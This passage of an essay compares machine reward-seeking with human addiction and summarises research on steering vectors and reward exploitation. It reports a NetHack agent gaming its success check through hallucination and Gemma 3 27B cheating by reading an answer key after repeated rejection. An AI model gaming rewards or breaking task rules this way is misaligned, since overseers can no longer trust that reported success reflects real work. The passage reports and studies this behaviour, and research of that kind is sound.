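In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied models' choices instead of asking them how they felt. They made a steering vector from the difference between a model's internal activity when it read passages about positive states, such as contentment, and when it read passages about negative ones, such as dread. A model wrote about two imaginary zones with meaningless names. The researchers then had it process the same text again, adding the vector only during the passages about one zone, and removed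 the vector before the model chose where to continue.

Positive steering made five of the seven models favour the steered zone, and negative steering made them avoid it, even though the text was identical in every condition. Steering had about the same effect when the passages described visits by someone called Maya, so the models seem to have stored the effect as a good or bad property of the zone rather than as a memory of how they had felt.

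Berg and Kaiser then gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, something closer to Olds's lever. After experiencing the steering, the model could use one tool to apply it again and another to remove it. With positive steering at full strength, the model reapplied it at the first opportunity in 13.5 percent of conversations. It tried the tool 10 percent of the time when it had experienced no steering, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But it removed full-strength negative steering on about 35 percent of turns, compared with 4 to 5 percent for positive steering and 7 percent for steering in random directions.

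This model escaped a negative state far more reliably than it sought a positive one, which is nearly the reverse of what the word "wireheading" suggests. The result is compatible with the experiment with euphoric images, because those images were designed to be chosen, whereas Berg and Kaiser's vector came from passages about feelings, and nothing guaranteed that the model would seek it out. Other models might also behave differently. Berg and Kaiser don't claim that the model experienced anything, and in one conversation it denied having personal experiences in the same turn that it removed the steering.

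These states might affect behaviour even if nobody feels them. Jhaveri and colleagues found that repeatedly rejecting the answers of another model, Gemma 3 27B, made it 38 percentage points more likely to break the rules by reading an answer key. The results are preliminary but didn't depend on steering.

### Where the human comparison breaks down

An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack appears to have exploited its reward by hallucinating. Researchers rewarded it for standing next to a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. *Motif* (2023) reports that the agent instead stayed near the start and killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared to it as random characters. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the software that checked for success also counted it as the Oracle and marked the task complete. Dharna and colleagues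 put the agent's success rate at 40 percent.

The agent was closer to Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box than to a drug user, because a false observation earned the reward. Its resemblance to a drug user was superficial, since hallucinating earned no reward by itself and the agent had to survive beside a monster until the right image appeared.

The comparison with people holds up better for learning. Metoyer's agents had an easy reward at every step and a larger one that required a sequence of correct actions. In Venniro's experiments, rats were less likely to choose company over a drug when the company came after a delay. Both the agents and the rats pursued the better reward less when it was harder to get. But the rats already knew what company was like, while most of the agents had never learned how to reach the larger reward.

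Craving is harder to find in machines. None of these experiments found anything like tolerance or withdrawal, or a model that asked for help to stop, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did. A model that learns which option it prefers during one conversation normally keeps none of that learning for the next, whereas a person who has used heroin for years carries the effects into every later choice.

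Unlike doctors, developers can also change an agent's reward, or penalize each press, and train the agent again from the beginning. Nobody can retrain a person's taste for sugar from birth, so attempts to reduce sugar consumption have to change the food, its price or the appetite of someone who already likes sugar.
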